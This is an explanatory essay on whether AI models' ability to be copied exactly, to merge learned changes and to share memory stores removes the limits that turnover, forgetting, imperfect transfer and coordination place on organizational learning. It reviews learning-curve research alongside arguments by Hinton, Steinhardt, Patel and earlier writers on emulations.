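# Whether perfect copying and weight sharing free AI from the limits on organizational learning

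## What limits how much an organization can learn?

Organizational learning is the improvement in an organization's work that comes with experience. A shipyard builds its tenth ship of a given design in fewer hours than its first, and an established pizza franchise usually makes a pizza more cheaply than a new one. Researchers have measured such gains since studies of aircraft costs in the 1930s. They have also found that the gains are easily lost when experienced people leave, and that what works in one plant often fails to reach the next.

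AI models have revived interest in these limits. Everything a model learns in training is stored in a file of numbers, so its owner can copy the model exactly and run thousands of copies at once. Some researchers and commentators infer that organizations staffed by AI would keep everything they learned and share it perfectly. Others expect the old limits to return in new forms. Following the dispute takes some knowledge of research on both firms and machine learning.

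### The learning curve

The standard description of learning in firms is the learning curve, in which the cost of making one more unit falls by roughly the same percentage each time a firm doubles the total number of units it has made. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) gives the classic formula as y = aQᵇ, where y is the cost (or the hours of labor) of the latest unit, Q is the number of units the firm has made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b, which is negative when costs fall, sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, called the progress ratio.

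Suppose the first unit takes 100 hours and the progress ratio is 80 percent, which makes b about −0.32. The second unit takes 80 hours, the fourth 64, the eighth about 51 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about 11. Each doubling cuts the hours per unit by 20 percent, but it saves fewer hours than the last and requires more additional units. Going from one unit to two saves 20 hours per unit, while going from 512 to 1,024 saves fewer than three and takes another 512 units.

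Curves of this kind also appear in bookselling, pizza franchises, and the making of semiconductors, ships and trucks. But the pace of learning varies widely between industries, and also within the same process or product, according to a review of more than 200 studies cited by Egelman and colleagues. In *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (1990), Linda Argote and Dennis Epple noted that some organizations show remarkable gains and others little or none. Among the reasons they listed were organizational forgetting, employee turnover, the transfer of knowledge from other products and organizations, and economies of scale. Economies of scale make the curve itself harder to interpret, because a firm that has made more units is often bigger too, and some of the fall in cost may come from its size.

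Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, calculate that United States output would roughly double if young firms were as productive as mature ones from the start and founders could tell in advance which ventures would last. Only about a quarter of the gain comes from higher productivity, and the rest comes from the larger number of firms that stay in business. The estimate is best read as a ceiling, because it assumes that the faster learning happens and leaves out the cost of adopting the technology behind it.

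### Four limits

Herbert Simon's *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1989) argues that all learning takes place in individual people's heads. An organization can therefore learn only when its members learn something or when it takes in new members who know things it didn't. Simon warned against speaking of an organization as "knowing" something, because it is usually more useful to ask who has the knowledge and whether that person has a part in the decision. A company may choose the wrong repair, for example, if the one engineer who understands the fault isn't consulted.

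**Knowledge lost through turnover and disuse.** Simon called turnover "a great enemy of long-term organizational memory", since people carry most of that memory in their heads and write down only a little of it. A machinist may retire without telling anyone which press jams in damp weather. Skills also fade without practice, so a shipyard that has built no tankers for six years may have to relearn how to build one. These losses are usually called organizational forgetting. Studies disagree about how large they are, and some find little or none.

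When people leave a firm, some of its knowledge remains in its products, technology and structure. Simon suggested an experiment to show how far structure alone might preserve a habit. Experimenters would train one group of five to pass every message through a coordinator and another group of five to pass messages around a ring, then swap members between the groups one pair at a time. Simon predicted that each group would keep its own pattern even after all its original members had gone. He believed someone had already run this experiment but could not find the reference, so the prediction is a conjecture. He also saw a benefit in forgetting, which removes obsolete knowledge, although it removes useful knowledge just as readily.

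**Imperfect transfer between people and sites.** What one person learns helps the firm only if others learn it too, and Simon described that spread as far from automatic or easy. Laboratories reject ideas out of pride because they did not invent them. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words, is also hard to pass on. For example, a bank branch that has cut its queues might send its checklist to a second branch, whose staff follow every line and see no change because the improvement depended on the first supervisor's sense of when to move people between counters. Researchers have measured how much experience carries over between shipyards, between shifts at a truck plant and between aircraft models, and the amount varies.

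**Miscommunication and coordination.** People who do different jobs can talk to each other and still fail to understand. Simon's example was product design, where designers often got far into their work before consulting anyone from manufacturing. An engineer might finish the drawings for a housing, learn that the factory cannot make it cheaply, and have to start again. Simon thought that designers and manufacturing engineers communicate well only when each side respects the other's expertise, and that this rarely happens unless enough of them have done some of the other side's work. Japanese manufacturers achieved this by moving engineers between departments during their careers, which works but is slow. The work of coordinating also grows faster than headcount. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to agree on something, and a hundred people form 4,950.

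**One limit on organizational learning is how little any one person can take in.** Simon estimated that a world-class expert knows about 50,000 "chunks", or familiar units of information, but stressed that this figure is right only to within a factor of ten. He was more certain that nobody becomes such an expert in less than ten years of full-time work. Managers face the same limit. A chief executive who spent a 2,000-hour working year listening to 200,000 employees could give each of them 36 seconds. Executives therefore rely on summaries and reports, each of which leaves something out.

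### How an AI model stores what it learns

The "expert systems" of the 1980s were programs that held a specialist's rules as explicit code. Simon noted that one motive for building them was to make an organization's memory less vulnerable to turnover. Today's AI models store knowledge very differently.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and works out the gradient, meaning the change to each weight that would most reduce the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process an enormous number of times. *Externalization in LLM Agents*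 (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as broad statistical patterns, knowledge of the world and habits of reasoning, compressed into the weights. A model can use this knowledge quickly and without looking anything up. But each piece of knowledge is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can simply find a fact and correct it as they would in a manual.

A model also works from its context, the text it has available during one session, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. One of Google's older models could take in a context of about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. But the context is lost when the session ends unless the user or the software saves it.

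Once a developer releases a model, it normally freezes the weights, so they do not change while the model is in use. If a customer corrects a mistake on Monday, the correction changes only the context of that session, and the same mistake can come back on Tuesday. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes freezing to the cost and complexity of constant updates. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that updates require computing equipment for training and a new round of evaluation and safety checks after every change, and that they risk damaging earlier abilities. Freezing also protects the model from malicious users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, points out that such users could easily teach the model to be racist if every user's feedback altered the weights.

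A copy is one running instance of a model. Because the weights are frozen, every copy has the same weights, but each has its own context. If a company uses a thousand copies to answer customers and one works out that a refund form is broken, the other 999 have no access to that discovery, because it exists only in one context. Pooling means using the experience of many copies to improve all of them, and it requires somebody to move the lesson from that context to somewhere the others can reach it.

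*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for teaching models over time, distinguishes between new ability that can accumulate in the weights and new ability that can accumulate in the software around the model, which includes stored notes and libraries of reusable skills.

The usual way to change a finished model's weights is fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of data. An insurer might fine-tune a copy on its own past claims to get a specialist in them. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities, because the same weights serve many purposes and a change that helps with claims may hurt something else. A popular precaution is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones beside them. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and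 adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take too many notes to manage.

The alternative is a memory store, which leaves the weights unchanged and holds written notes or lessons that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) saves and later reads back into its context. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, an agent finishes a task, receives feedback, and then writes one short rule in the form "when this happens, do that". Other software screens the rule for harmful or worthless content and merges duplicates. Any agent connected to the store can later search it and load the relevant rules into its own context.

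The researchers tested this on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, each attempted four times. The baseline agents could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. When an agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the right answer after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the baseline. The notes even helped a different company's model. These are large gains, but the researchers work for the company that makes the store, and their test repeated the same tasks with perfectly accurate feedback, which few workplaces do.

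People can inspect written notes, edit them and pass them from one agent to another, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) observes. The same paper notes a drawback: in most existing systems the notes keep accumulating, and the model has to work through more of them with every question. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, has a more basic objection. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from August 2026, Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries once and leaves notes for the next. Patel argues that however long the line, no notes will let the next student play well at the first attempt. This is the problem of tacit knowledge again, and Patel concludes that experience must at some point go into the weights. That could mean creating a fork, a separate version of the weights for one user or organization, or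 merging the lessons of many forks into a main model, which Patel concedes may be harder.

### The proposed remedies

Most of the digital remedies in the table come from an earlier essay by Patel, *What fully automated firms will look like*, which imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Patel uses "merging" for any way of bringing what separate copies have learned back into one model, though its usual technical meaning is combining the weights of several specialist models into one without further training. Patel also expects copies to send each other latent representations, the arrays of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, instead of writing messages.

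| Limit | Cause in firms | Proposed digital remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge lost through turnover and disuse | Know-how sits mostly in people's heads; people leave, and skills fade without practice | Save the weights and start new copies of the skilled worker, tacit knowledge included |
| Imperfect transfer between people and sites | People teach slowly and cannot put everything they know into words | Merge what separate copies have learned into one model, or give them all the same memory store |
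| Miscommunication and the cost of coordination | Colleagues understand the work differently and spend time reaching agreement | Run workers and managers as copies of one model that exchange latent representations |
| The small amount any one person can take in | Expertise takes about ten years, and managers see only summaries | Have one central model learn from everything that all the copies see |

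## What is claimed for AI that can copy and merge what it learns?

The best-known argument that AI can learn as a group comes from Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who helped introduce backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients. His argument starts from the fact that a digital program does the same thing on any suitable computer, so if one computer breaks, its owner can load the program onto another.

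### Hinton's argument from shared weights

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls digital models "immortal" because what they learn can be copied to other hardware. He compares them with analog computers that engineers could build to exploit the quirks of their own hardware, as a brain does. These would use far less power, but whatever one had learned would be lost when its hardware failed. It could teach a newer machine only by having that machine imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". People teach in much the same way. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his lectures, describes a speaker producing words and a listener learning by predicting them.

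Digital copies have a faster way to share what they learn. Suppose a developer starts a thousand copies of one model with identical weights and gives each a different pile of text. Each copy calculates how to change its weights to learn from its own pile. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so their weights remain identical and each copy gains something from all thousand piles after reading only one. Hinton calls the procedure "very democratic" in CEOInterviews' interview *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

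He then compares how much information each method can carry. A spoken sentence holds about 100 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share what they learned, roughly ten billion times as much. Someone speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to convey a trillion bits.

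The figure varies from talk to talk. *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, Stellar Moments' summary of a different lecture, describes two digital agents sharing a billion bits, which lowers the ratio to ten million. Both ratios are enormous, but they compare only the size of the messages, not how much new knowledge is in them. A copy that has learned only that a refund form is broken still sends a change for every weight it adjusted. And a person can learn a lot from a 100-bit sentence because they already know most of what it is about.

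Hinton uses weight sharing to explain why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. According to Stellar Moments, he also notes that GPT-5 has only about 1 percent as many connections as a human brain. He had always believed that AI would get smarter as it became more like the brain, but the argument changed his mind. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls realizing that digital models had something "much better than our brains". His 2023 lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* also compares digital and biological intelligence.

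Developers do train large models by running many copies side by side and combining their gradients at each step, but they do this before freezing the weights. The copies start each step with the same weights, and the developer scores them all by the same measure of error. Copies that had spent a month learning in a thousand different offices would have neither in common, so it is a separate mathematical question whether averaging would preserve what each had learned.

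### A forecast of 2,500 years of learning in a day

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who credits Hinton with the argument, forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) that copies of a leading model in 2030 could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day. He imagined a version of ChatGPT that learned from every conversation, with a central server averaging what the copies learned. A million copies would get through 114 years of conversation in an hour.

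The daily figure assumes a million copies running at human speed. A million days is about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds down. He estimates the number of copies in two ways.

The first claim is that an organization that has just trained a large model has enough computers to run a great many copies of it. Steinhardt takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, and calculates that the computing used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at that speed. For a 2030 model he projects 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If training takes no more than 1.2 years, the same computers could then run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

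The second starts from demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes of text, which comes to roughly 50,000 person-days of text every day. A future service with 20 times as much use would produce a million person-days of text every day.

Steinhardt also has to assume that learning in parallel wastes little. Developers already average gradients over batches of millions of examples before each update, and he cites research predicting little waste below a "critical batch size", beyond which larger batches help much less.

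The result measures experience. It would measure learning only if a copy learned as much from an hour of conversation as a person does, which Steinhardt doesn't show. He warns elsewhere in the forecast that a 2030 model would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that digital workers would still have to spend time collecting data from the outside world.

### Patel's automated firm

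Patel applies the idea to a whole company. *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is set in a future where AI can do basically anything a human can. Patel says at the start that he is 25 percent sure the picture as a whole roughly describes how such firms will work. He argues that people pay too much attention to how clever a single model will be and too little to the fact that firms can copy, merge, scale, distill and evolve AI workers because they are digital.

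**Copying.** Today's firms can grow only as fast as they can hire and train people. An AI firm with one superb AI engineer could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers equal to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". The firm would pay for the training once and use it thousands of times, so it could afford to give each engineer the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together.

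In Patel's account, management changes even more. An AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could run on as many chips as the company gave it. Its copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel expects this to remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue something other than the company's interests.

Patel's firm centers on "mega-Sundar", a model that constantly sends out specialized copies and merges what they learn back into itself. He compares it to Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from the driving records of millions of drivers. He expects mega-Sundar to learn from written summaries, shared latent representations and "surgical" changes to the weights that insert a particular insight, rather than rely on what he calls a naive process of averaging updates. Because the copies would exchange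 latent representations directly, he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He also expects the firm to preserve and share every bit of tacit knowledge that its millions of copies pick up.

Patel's claim goes well beyond Hinton's. Hinton describes a procedure that developers use every day, while Patel names several others and gives no evidence that any of them can move tacit knowledge between copies without loss. In a footnote, Patel writes that firms may want AI workers to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight. Leaders of human organizations insist on simple messages for the same reason.

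Patel's argument that sharing matters so much draws on Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve. Henrich describes societies as "collective brains" that differ in inventiveness largely because information spreads more freely in some than in others. Patel adds that, over thousands of years, population size seems to have been the main influence on how quickly a society produced new ideas. An AI firm would have an enormous population and, if Patel is right about merging, knowledge would pass perfectly between its members. But Henrich's societies are made up of different people, and a million copies of one model may produce a much narrower range of ideas.

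**Scaling and distilling.** Patel thinks that once labor costs only the computing it uses, the expensive jobs will be those that reward a lot of thinking. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on mega-Sundar, which could simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover and compare a thousand alternative strategies. Ordinary jobs would go to distilled copies, which are trained to reproduce part of what a larger model can do. Patel expects these copies to specialize in skills, which seem to take up many weights, but to share most of their factual knowledge, which takes up few. Llama-7B, a small model with seven billion weights, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has.

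**Evolving.** Patel thinks the ability to evolve is the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones. He takes the point from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why an exceptional corporation doesn't clone itself and take over every market, and answered that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel argues that an AI firm could copy itself, including its culture and know-how, so successful firms would multiply and the next generation would start from their best practices. For example, an investor could start a hundred hardware companies, each run by a copy of an AI Elon Musk.

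Patel doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the economy. He thinks a company that planned everything internally could lose touch with its customers and would still need profits and losses to correct it. Although copying removes the principal-agent problem inside the firm, he expects a worse one between the AI managers, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing.

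### From learning on the job to superintelligence

Patel made a stronger claim in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, and he began by complaining that a model could learn his style during a session but lost all of it when the session ended. Because of this, he estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day.

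Patel expected a sudden jump once somebody fixed this weakness. Copies doing different jobs across the economy would learn from them as people do, but they could also "amalgamate their learnings", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought such an AI might quite rapidly become a superintelligence with no further algorithmic progress, though learning on the job would itself be a major algorithmic advance. He gave AI even odds of matching human learning in any white-collar job by 2032.

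Patel's argument requires that a copy learn from its work about as well as a person does, and that the lessons of all the copies then combine in one model. He discusses the first requirement at length but asserts the second without arguing for it. If both hold, the AI could do every job as well as a good employee and would have more breadth than any human, but Patel doesn't explain how much that breadth would improve its performance in each job.

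Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the superintelligence claim reasonable in a response to the essay, but warned that the change might be slower if learning from few examples takes a lot of computing. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI developers would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many, to train a single model. A method that needed no more examples or computing than a brain does would therefore make AI vastly superhuman almost at once. He thought that AI systems of the time were much worse than people at learning from few examples and at judging whether they had done something well.

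Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected flexible learning on the job to arrive sooner, and gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He thought developers would fine-tune their models every week at first and later every day, on data that included more and more real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also expected it before 2032, but doubted that it would look much like human learning, since models can use memory stores, tools and small sets of added weights. These disagreements were about dates, costs and methods, and neither Greenblatt nor Kokotajlo questioned whether the copies' lessons would combine.

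### Earlier versions of the idea

Much of the earlier writing on this subject concerns emulations, or "uploads", which are hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular person's brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman asked what groups of copied emulations could do if their members were willing to be deleted for the good of the group. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

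Shulman also suggested teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best to create the next generation. This is a way to learn from many copies without merging them, but it's wasteful, because whatever the other copies learned is lost when the employer deletes them. He also saw regular deletion as a way to keep copies loyal. Copies with different experiences may come to want different things, and replacing them with the saved original prevents this, but it also erases what they learned on the job.

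In a 2009 mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Kaj Sotala complained that most writing about uploads treated them as a society of separate individuals. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, described several ways they might be less separate. One mind could master a skill and pass it to the rest as a self-contained module. Copies would also misunderstand each other less, because misunderstandings often arise when people connect the same words to different concepts. Sotala warned that such advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Today's models are hard to understand and modify, but Hinton's averaging gets around part of this difficulty, because a program can average weight changes that nobody understands.

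Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his passage about a billion copies of an AI program that synchronize their databases, so that each one knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Bostrom added that the copies must store what they know in a standard format, so the method wouldn't work between just any two AI systems, or among the first brain emulations. Copies of one neural network come close to meeting this condition because each weight is in the same place in every copy, although further training may change what a weight does.

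In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy with copying but no merging. He assumes that engineers can copy an emulation of a human brain exactly, including its memories and habits, but understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks. Once copies have had separate experiences, nobody can recombine them. Firms still gain a lot, since they can train one worker and copy it many times. But most of the work goes to "spurs", copies that a worker makes for a task and that end or retire within a day. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the firm loses the chance to learn from what they do. Longer-lived emulations do learn, though they grow less flexible with age and have to retire after a few centuries of subjective time. Politics also persists, because groups of copies favor their own members and lobby for advantage.

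### Five propositions

Hanson's economy shows that the claim has parts that can be true or false independently. There are five of them.

1. Exact copying: a firm can reproduce a trained AI worker with all its skills, including the tacit ones. This would fail if part of the skill lay outside the weights and the firm didn't copy that part too.
2. No loss: once an AI firm has learned something, it keeps it. This would fail if new training damaged old abilities, or if the firm could no longer run or use what it had saved.
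3. Lossless merging: a firm can combine what separate copies have learned in one model, and the model is then as good at each task as the copy that learned it.
4. Perfect communication: copies of one model understand each other fully and want the same things, even after they have worked on different tasks.
5. Gains that grow with the number of copies: each additional copy adds about as much learning as the one before, so a million copies learn roughly a million times as much as one.

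Hanson's economy would need only exact copying. Steinhardt's 2,500 years of learning a day also require the copies' lessons to combine, and to keep adding up as the number of copies approaches a million. Patel's automated firm depends on all five to some degree, but his June 2025 argument could hold despite a good deal of miscommunication, as long as the merging worked.

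## Does copying end the loss of knowledge when workers leave?

The faster ordinary firms forget, the more an AI firm would gain by never losing what it learned. Economists have measured the rate of forgetting mainly in shipyards and aircraft plants. Early studies found that firms lost a large part of their know-how every month, but several later ones put the loss at a few percent or close to zero.

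### How fast firms forget

Most of these studies use the learning curve with one change. In place of the total number of units a firm has made, they put a stock of knowledge that can shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock in month t, q(t) is the firm's output in that month, and λ is the share of the previous month's stock that the firm still has. When λ is 1, K is the firm's total output to date. When λ is 0.95, the firm loses 5 percent of its stock each month. Researchers choose the λ that best fits the firm's record of labor hours or costs. Slow periods matter a great deal for the estimate because a firm that forgets nothing should need no more hours per unit after a lull than before it.

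The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Many yards built nearly the same ship and some opened later than others, so researchers can compare yards with different amounts of experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly. The ordinary learning curve counts every ship a yard has ever built, so it greatly overstates how much of the learning lasts.

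Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to wartime records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. With these fuller records, Thompson could account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more hours to build it, and those extra hours can look like forgetting if the data don't show the switch.

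César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how economies build up know-how, compares the two studies in his 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on Hidalgo's work, reports a monthly loss of knowledge of 15 to 25 percent in the first study and 3 to 6 percent in Thompson's. A yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge in about a year at 6 percent a month, and in almost two years at 3 percent.

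Lanier Benkard (2000) used the labor that went into each L-1011 airliner to estimate that Lockheed, its maker, kept 61 percent of its experience over a year, a loss of about 4 percent a month. But Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit the data at least as well. Two of the three researchers had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and knew what happened on its assembly line when production slowed.

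*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes their two tests. The first looked at strikes at both companies, when supervisors replaced the usual workers on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. This suggests that individual workers got a little rusty but the organization lost no knowledge, although a strike is a mild test because the supervisors kept practicing.

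The second test used a model of production costs that included strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. It closely matched the real costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, including their rise when orders picked up and the factory had to speed up. The L-1011 result is less certain because the researchers had no record of parts shortages and used a substitute measure. There too, forgetting played a much smaller part than Benkard had found.

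### What forgetting costs

Suppose a firm makes the same amount every month and loses 5 percent of its knowledge each month, near the top of Thompson's range. Its stock of knowledge, measured in months of output, reaches about 9 after one year and 14 after two. It levels off near 20, where the 5 percent lost each month equals the one month of output added. A firm that loses nothing has a stock of 100 after 100 months.

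The second firm therefore has five times as much knowledge, which is about 2.3 doublings. If unit cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling, eliminating forgetting makes the second firm's unit cost about 40 percent lower than the first's (0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.6).

The table repeats the calculation for the published estimates, with the same 20 percent curve in every row.

| Estimate | Knowledge lost per month | Share left after a year without production | Where the stock levels off, in months of output | Cut in unit cost from ending forgetting, after 100 months |
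|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 3% | 4 | 65% |
| Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 14% | 7 | 58% |
| Thompson, high | 6% | 48% | 17 | 44% |
| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 25 | 37% |
| Thompson, low | 3% | 69% | 33 | 31% |
| No forgetting | 0% | 100% | never | 0% |

The gain builds slowly. After one year, the firm that forgets nothing has costs only about 8 percent lower than the firm that loses 5 percent a month. Fast growth also reduces the gain, because most of a growing firm's experience is recent. If output grew by 5 percent a month, ending forgetting would eventually double the stock of knowledge and cut costs by 20 percent instead of 40. So ending forgetting would help most in an old firm that makes the same thing at a steady rate.

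### What a copy keeps

Copying can help with only some causes of forgetting. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated two of these causes using ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They could trace performance to individual paramedics. Earlier researchers had only firm totals, so they had to treat departed workers' experience as if it were as useful as that of current staff.

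David and Brachet found that turnover did twice as much damage as the fading of individual paramedics' skills. The ratio may be lower elsewhere, because ambulance companies lose staff often and must send whichever crew is close and free, so they can rarely give new paramedics the easier calls.

If the same ratio held in the firm that loses 5 percent a month, keeping every worker would still leave a loss of about 1.7 percent a month from fading skills. After 100 months, the firm's costs would be about 25 percent lower, compared with 40 percent lower if it also prevented skills from fading.

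An AI firm could prevent knowledge loss from both turnover and disuse. Copies don't resign, and a file of weights that nobody has used for six years works exactly as it did before. The file also holds tacit skill, which human firms find hardest to save. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells Hidalgo's example of Moses Brown, a New England manufacturer who had a spinning machine based on a British design. Brown couldn't run it properly until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in Britain, arrived and fixed it. A firm whose AI worker had skills like Slater's could copy that worker.

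Saved knowledge can still go out of date. David and Brachet point out that new technology makes old experience less valuable, whoever has it. A copy that prepares tax returns perfectly under last year's rules will make mistakes when the rules change, even if its weights are intact.

A more serious weakness is that a copy with frozen weights adds nothing to them. In the model above, its λ is 1 but its q is 0, so its stock of knowledge never changes. That stock starts very high, because training gave the copy more general knowledge than any new employee has. But after ten years of work in a warehouse, its weights would still hold nothing about the warehouse, while a human employee would have learned within months which supplier is always late.

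A copy's context holds what it learns on the job, and the firm must save that context separately. The most complete method is to save all of it and load it into a new copy, which can then continue as if it had done the earlier work itself. No employer can do this with a departing employee. But a context has a maximum length, which a long job eventually reaches. Software often handles this by having the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary. Zahn and Chana (2026), cited by Tablan and colleagues, found that this process lost 60 percent of the facts and dropped some instructions about how the model should behave, without any warning.

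### Notes from one copy to the next

Some writers on AI think careful notes could do most of what human memory does in a firm. They call this "prosaic continual learning" because it needs no new way of updating weights. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that always stay in its context, such as which language a client prefers, and a longer record to look up when needed.

In the supporters' example, a model can hold a million tokens of context. It keeps half free for the current task and writes 1,000 tokens of short notes after each of ten tasks a day, so the notes fill the other half in 50 days. Supporters expect that by then the developer will have released a better version that can read the notes, shorten them and continue. The notes carry what the firm has taught the model, while improvements in general ability come from the new versions.

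Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out which of the things it now knows would be new to a fresh copy. The bank-service test by Tablan and colleagues gives some idea of how well this works. The 2.6-fold gain from corrections was a rise in the average success rate from 6 to 17 percent, using Mistral's Mistral Large. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, the rate rose from 25 to 40 percent.

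The stored rules did not fade, but the agents' performance was less reliable. After solving a task with the help of corrections, Mistral Large solved the same task on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time, and Sonnet 83 percent. Some of these failures are due to chance, since Sonnet repeated a success 70 percent of the time with no notes. An agent may also fail to search for a rule it needs, or apply a rule to a customer whose case only looks similar. So if λ measures how well the work goes, a firm can keep its stored text forever without having a λ of 1.

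The lessons also did not noticeably help agents with new tasks. When an agent first met one of the later tasks, the store already held rules from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without a store. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. In a real bank, one lesson might help with many cases. Until someone shows this, the test is evidence only that notes help an agent with a problem it has met before, which is a narrower kind of learning than an employee's growing competence.

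### Skills that do not fit into notes

The main argument against relying on notes is Patel's example of saxophone students who each pass written advice to the next. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he uses it to support the broader claim that AI workers will never do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only pass notes from session to session.

The example is persuasive partly because the students are beginners. A professional saxophonist who takes over a seat in a band already has the skill and might need only a page about tempos and cues. An AI model is like the professional in work that its training covered well, such as common programming languages, but closer to the beginner in work that few people have written about, such as judging from the sound of a particular press that it is about to jam. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for know-how specific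 to one workplace, which is also what a firm loses when its people leave.

The bank test gives his argument some support. By the fourth attempt, the agents had received the correct sequence of actions after every failure, yet Sonnet still failed 49 of the 97 tasks and Mistral Large failed 74. Even without a memory store, missing information was often not the main obstacle in this benchmark. When researchers put each task's most important documents into the instructions, the best models succeeded only about 40 percent of the time.

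But these failures don't prove that the missing skill can't be put into words. The agent could write only one short rule after each attempt and had to decide for itself when to search the store. Longer notes or a better search might have prevented some of the failures. A more direct test would give one copy notes on an experience, fine-tune another copy on the same experience, and compare the two on new tasks.

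If Patel is right, the firm has to train the experience into the weights. Copying then becomes valuable again, because the firm needs to train only one copy and can reproduce the result, including its tacit skill. But new training can damage old abilities, a risk the firm avoids when it keeps the weights frozen.

### Replacing the model is also turnover

An AI firm never loses a worker to retirement, but it does replace its models. Developers release new versions every few months, and a firm that adopts one stops using the old version for at least some of its work. Patel compares changing AI provider to firing an employee who has spent months learning about the organization and training a replacement from scratch. He expects switching to be expensive enough that providers could charge existing customers high prices.

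Patel has in mind models that learn from session to session. What a firm loses when it changes models depends on where that learning is stored. If it is in fine-tuned weights, the firm can't simply move it to the new model, because the changes fit only the old one. Suppose a firm fine-tuned its AI workers every month and changed to a new model once a year. It would never have more than 12 months of its own experience in the weights, less than the 20 months at which the human firm in the earlier example levelled off. Unlike the human firm, the AI firm can keep a full record of the old model's work and train the new one on it. That costs money each time and works only as well as the training does.

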